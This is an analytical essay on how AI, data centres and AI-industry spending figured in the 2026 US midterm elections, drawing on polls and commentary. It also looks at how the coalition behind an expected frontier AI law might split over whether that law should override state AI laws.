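Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, lists three AI worries that candidates of both parties raised: lost jobs, electricity bills linked to data centres, and children's safety around chatbots. The list does not include discrimination or extinction. In *AI & Jobs*, Leicht had expected Democrats to adopt a message about jobs and big technology companies.

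*Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes one exception, an advert in Montana in which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano warned that AI might cause human extinction. The Democratic attack on Republicans who had backed a bill with $80 billion in tax breaks for data-centre developers was far more typical.

How much AI and data centres mattered to voters depends on the poll question. In a New York Times/Siena poll that let people name any issue, fewer than 0.5% chose AI or data centres as the most important one for their vote. In NBC's exit poll, 56% called them a crucial or major factor. Both results can be true, because voters may call an issue a major factor when asked about it but not raise it themselves. Adam Kovacevich, a technology lobbyist, pointed out that AI and data centres rated lowest of the five issues in the exit poll.

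Writers disagreed about how much AI affected the midterm results. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thought opposition to data centres had helped to shape key races, and The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributed the Democrats' victories partly to anxiety about AI. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concluded that AI had not decided people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Hashim's conclusion seems safer, since voters were also angry about prices, a war and corruption.

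Merchant (2026), in *A generative election*, answered that voters know inequality, data centres and billionaires who try to buy elections are linked, and see them as one problem. Koebler (2026) made the same case in his headline, *‘There Is One Fight’*. This is the shared-opponent argument alone, with no premise about how AI systems fail.

### The money on the winning side

The campaign spending is a harder test of that argument. According to Gage, political groups focused on AI spent $72.3 million. The industry's main network, Leading the Future, took money from Marc Andreessen, from his business partner and from OpenAI's president, and wanted a single federal law to preempt state laws. It lost all three competitive general-election races it entered.

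Two kinds of group opposed it. The Public First network, which wants binding rules for the most advanced models because it fears a catastrophe, supported candidates of both parties. The Democrats it backed won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote California's two bills on catastrophic AI risk, but most of the Republicans lost. Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, which is funded by teachers' unions and technology workers, focused on defeating candidates, and all 11 they targeted lost.

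Most of those targets were Republicans in a terrible year for Republicans, so the record proves little, as Gage warns. The Los Angeles race is more informative because a wave against Trump can't explain the result. Jimmy Gomez, a sitting Democrat, lost there to a challenger from the left who attacked him for having the AI industry's support.

A shared opponent was enough to win races, but the allies don't agree on who that opponent is. Guardrails Alliance said its goal was "to make AI money politically toxic", but Public First's non-profit arm received $40 million from Anthropic. Anyone who thinks AI companies have too much power will see an AI company that spends money on elections as part of the problem, even when it asks for regulation. Gage lists AI ethics as a separate faction, with influence but no election spending, so the people who had worked longest on discrimination spent nothing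 on the races.

### Writing the bill

Hashim expects Congress to pass a strong law on frontier AI early in 2027, with tough safety standards, compulsory testing, and government approval of the most powerful models. Such a law would be very different from what candidates had promised, and it would still need Trump's signature.

| Worry | What the expected law would do about it |
|---|---|
| Catastrophe | testing and approval before release |
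| Lost jobs | nothing directly |
| Electricity bills | nothing directly, though Hashim thinks a separate pause on data centres is possible |
| Children and chatbots | little, unless Congress adds rules for them |
| Discrimination | nothing directly, but states could keep many of their own laws |

Voters who were angry about their bills elected politicians who may now regulate superintelligence. Hashim argues that with 56 Senate seats, Democrats would need only four Republicans to overcome a filibuster, and that fewer politicians now fear the industry's money. This argument does not depend on voters having been persuaded that data centres and rogue AI belong on one continuum. Some Republicans drew a similar lesson. Spicer (2026), in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026*, urged his party to pass AI safety legislation so that it could win the issue by 2028.

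Congress may take up discrimination again, but in an unfamiliar form. WilmerHale expects legislators to ask companies how they test for bias, "especially when that bias aligns with foreign government-sponsored narratives". Legislators are also likely to examine what has become of the former US AI Safety Institute, which has been renamed twice and now has "Super Intelligence" in its name.

Some differences between the partners would remain however a bill was drafted. The New Republic's *A Michigan Dem Just Dropped an AI Plan Even Tougher Than Bernie’s* reported that Abdul El-Sayed, who ran for the Senate in Michigan, joined Senator Bernie Sanders in calling for public ownership as well as regulation. Public ownership would answer a complaint about billionaires, but it would not reassure someone who thinks nobody can control superintelligence. Senator Elizabeth Warren has combined the two worries,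 attacking Anthropic for warning of existential risk while planning a stock-market listing that might leave Americans "holding the bag if the AI bubble bursts". But an investor-protection rule and a limit on training are still separate clauses that face different opponents.

The partners would find it hardest to stay together over preemption. Suppose Trump agreed to sign a law requiring government approval for the most powerful models, but only if it also cancelled the states' AI laws. A campaigner who expects extinction within years might accept, because one strong national rule would be worth more than several weak state ones. A civil-rights group would lose its laws on hiring software, and an actors' union might lose its laws on cloned voices, in return for protection from a danger that neither had campaigned on. A choice like this may well arise. Obernolte and Trahan's original FRONTIER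 Act would have preempted some state laws, and Hashim expected the law that passes to do so too, though more narrowly. Trahan's later revision would leave stronger state laws in place, so the question is still open.

It is unclear from the June poll which side the public would take. Only 16% wanted to bar states from regulating AI, and the AI Policy Institute reports that 70% want states to keep some authority. But 50% chose to let states act only until Congress passes a law, and only 20% wanted states to set their own rules indefinitely. The 50% and the 16% together mean that about two-thirds of voters might accept a national law that replaced the states' rules.
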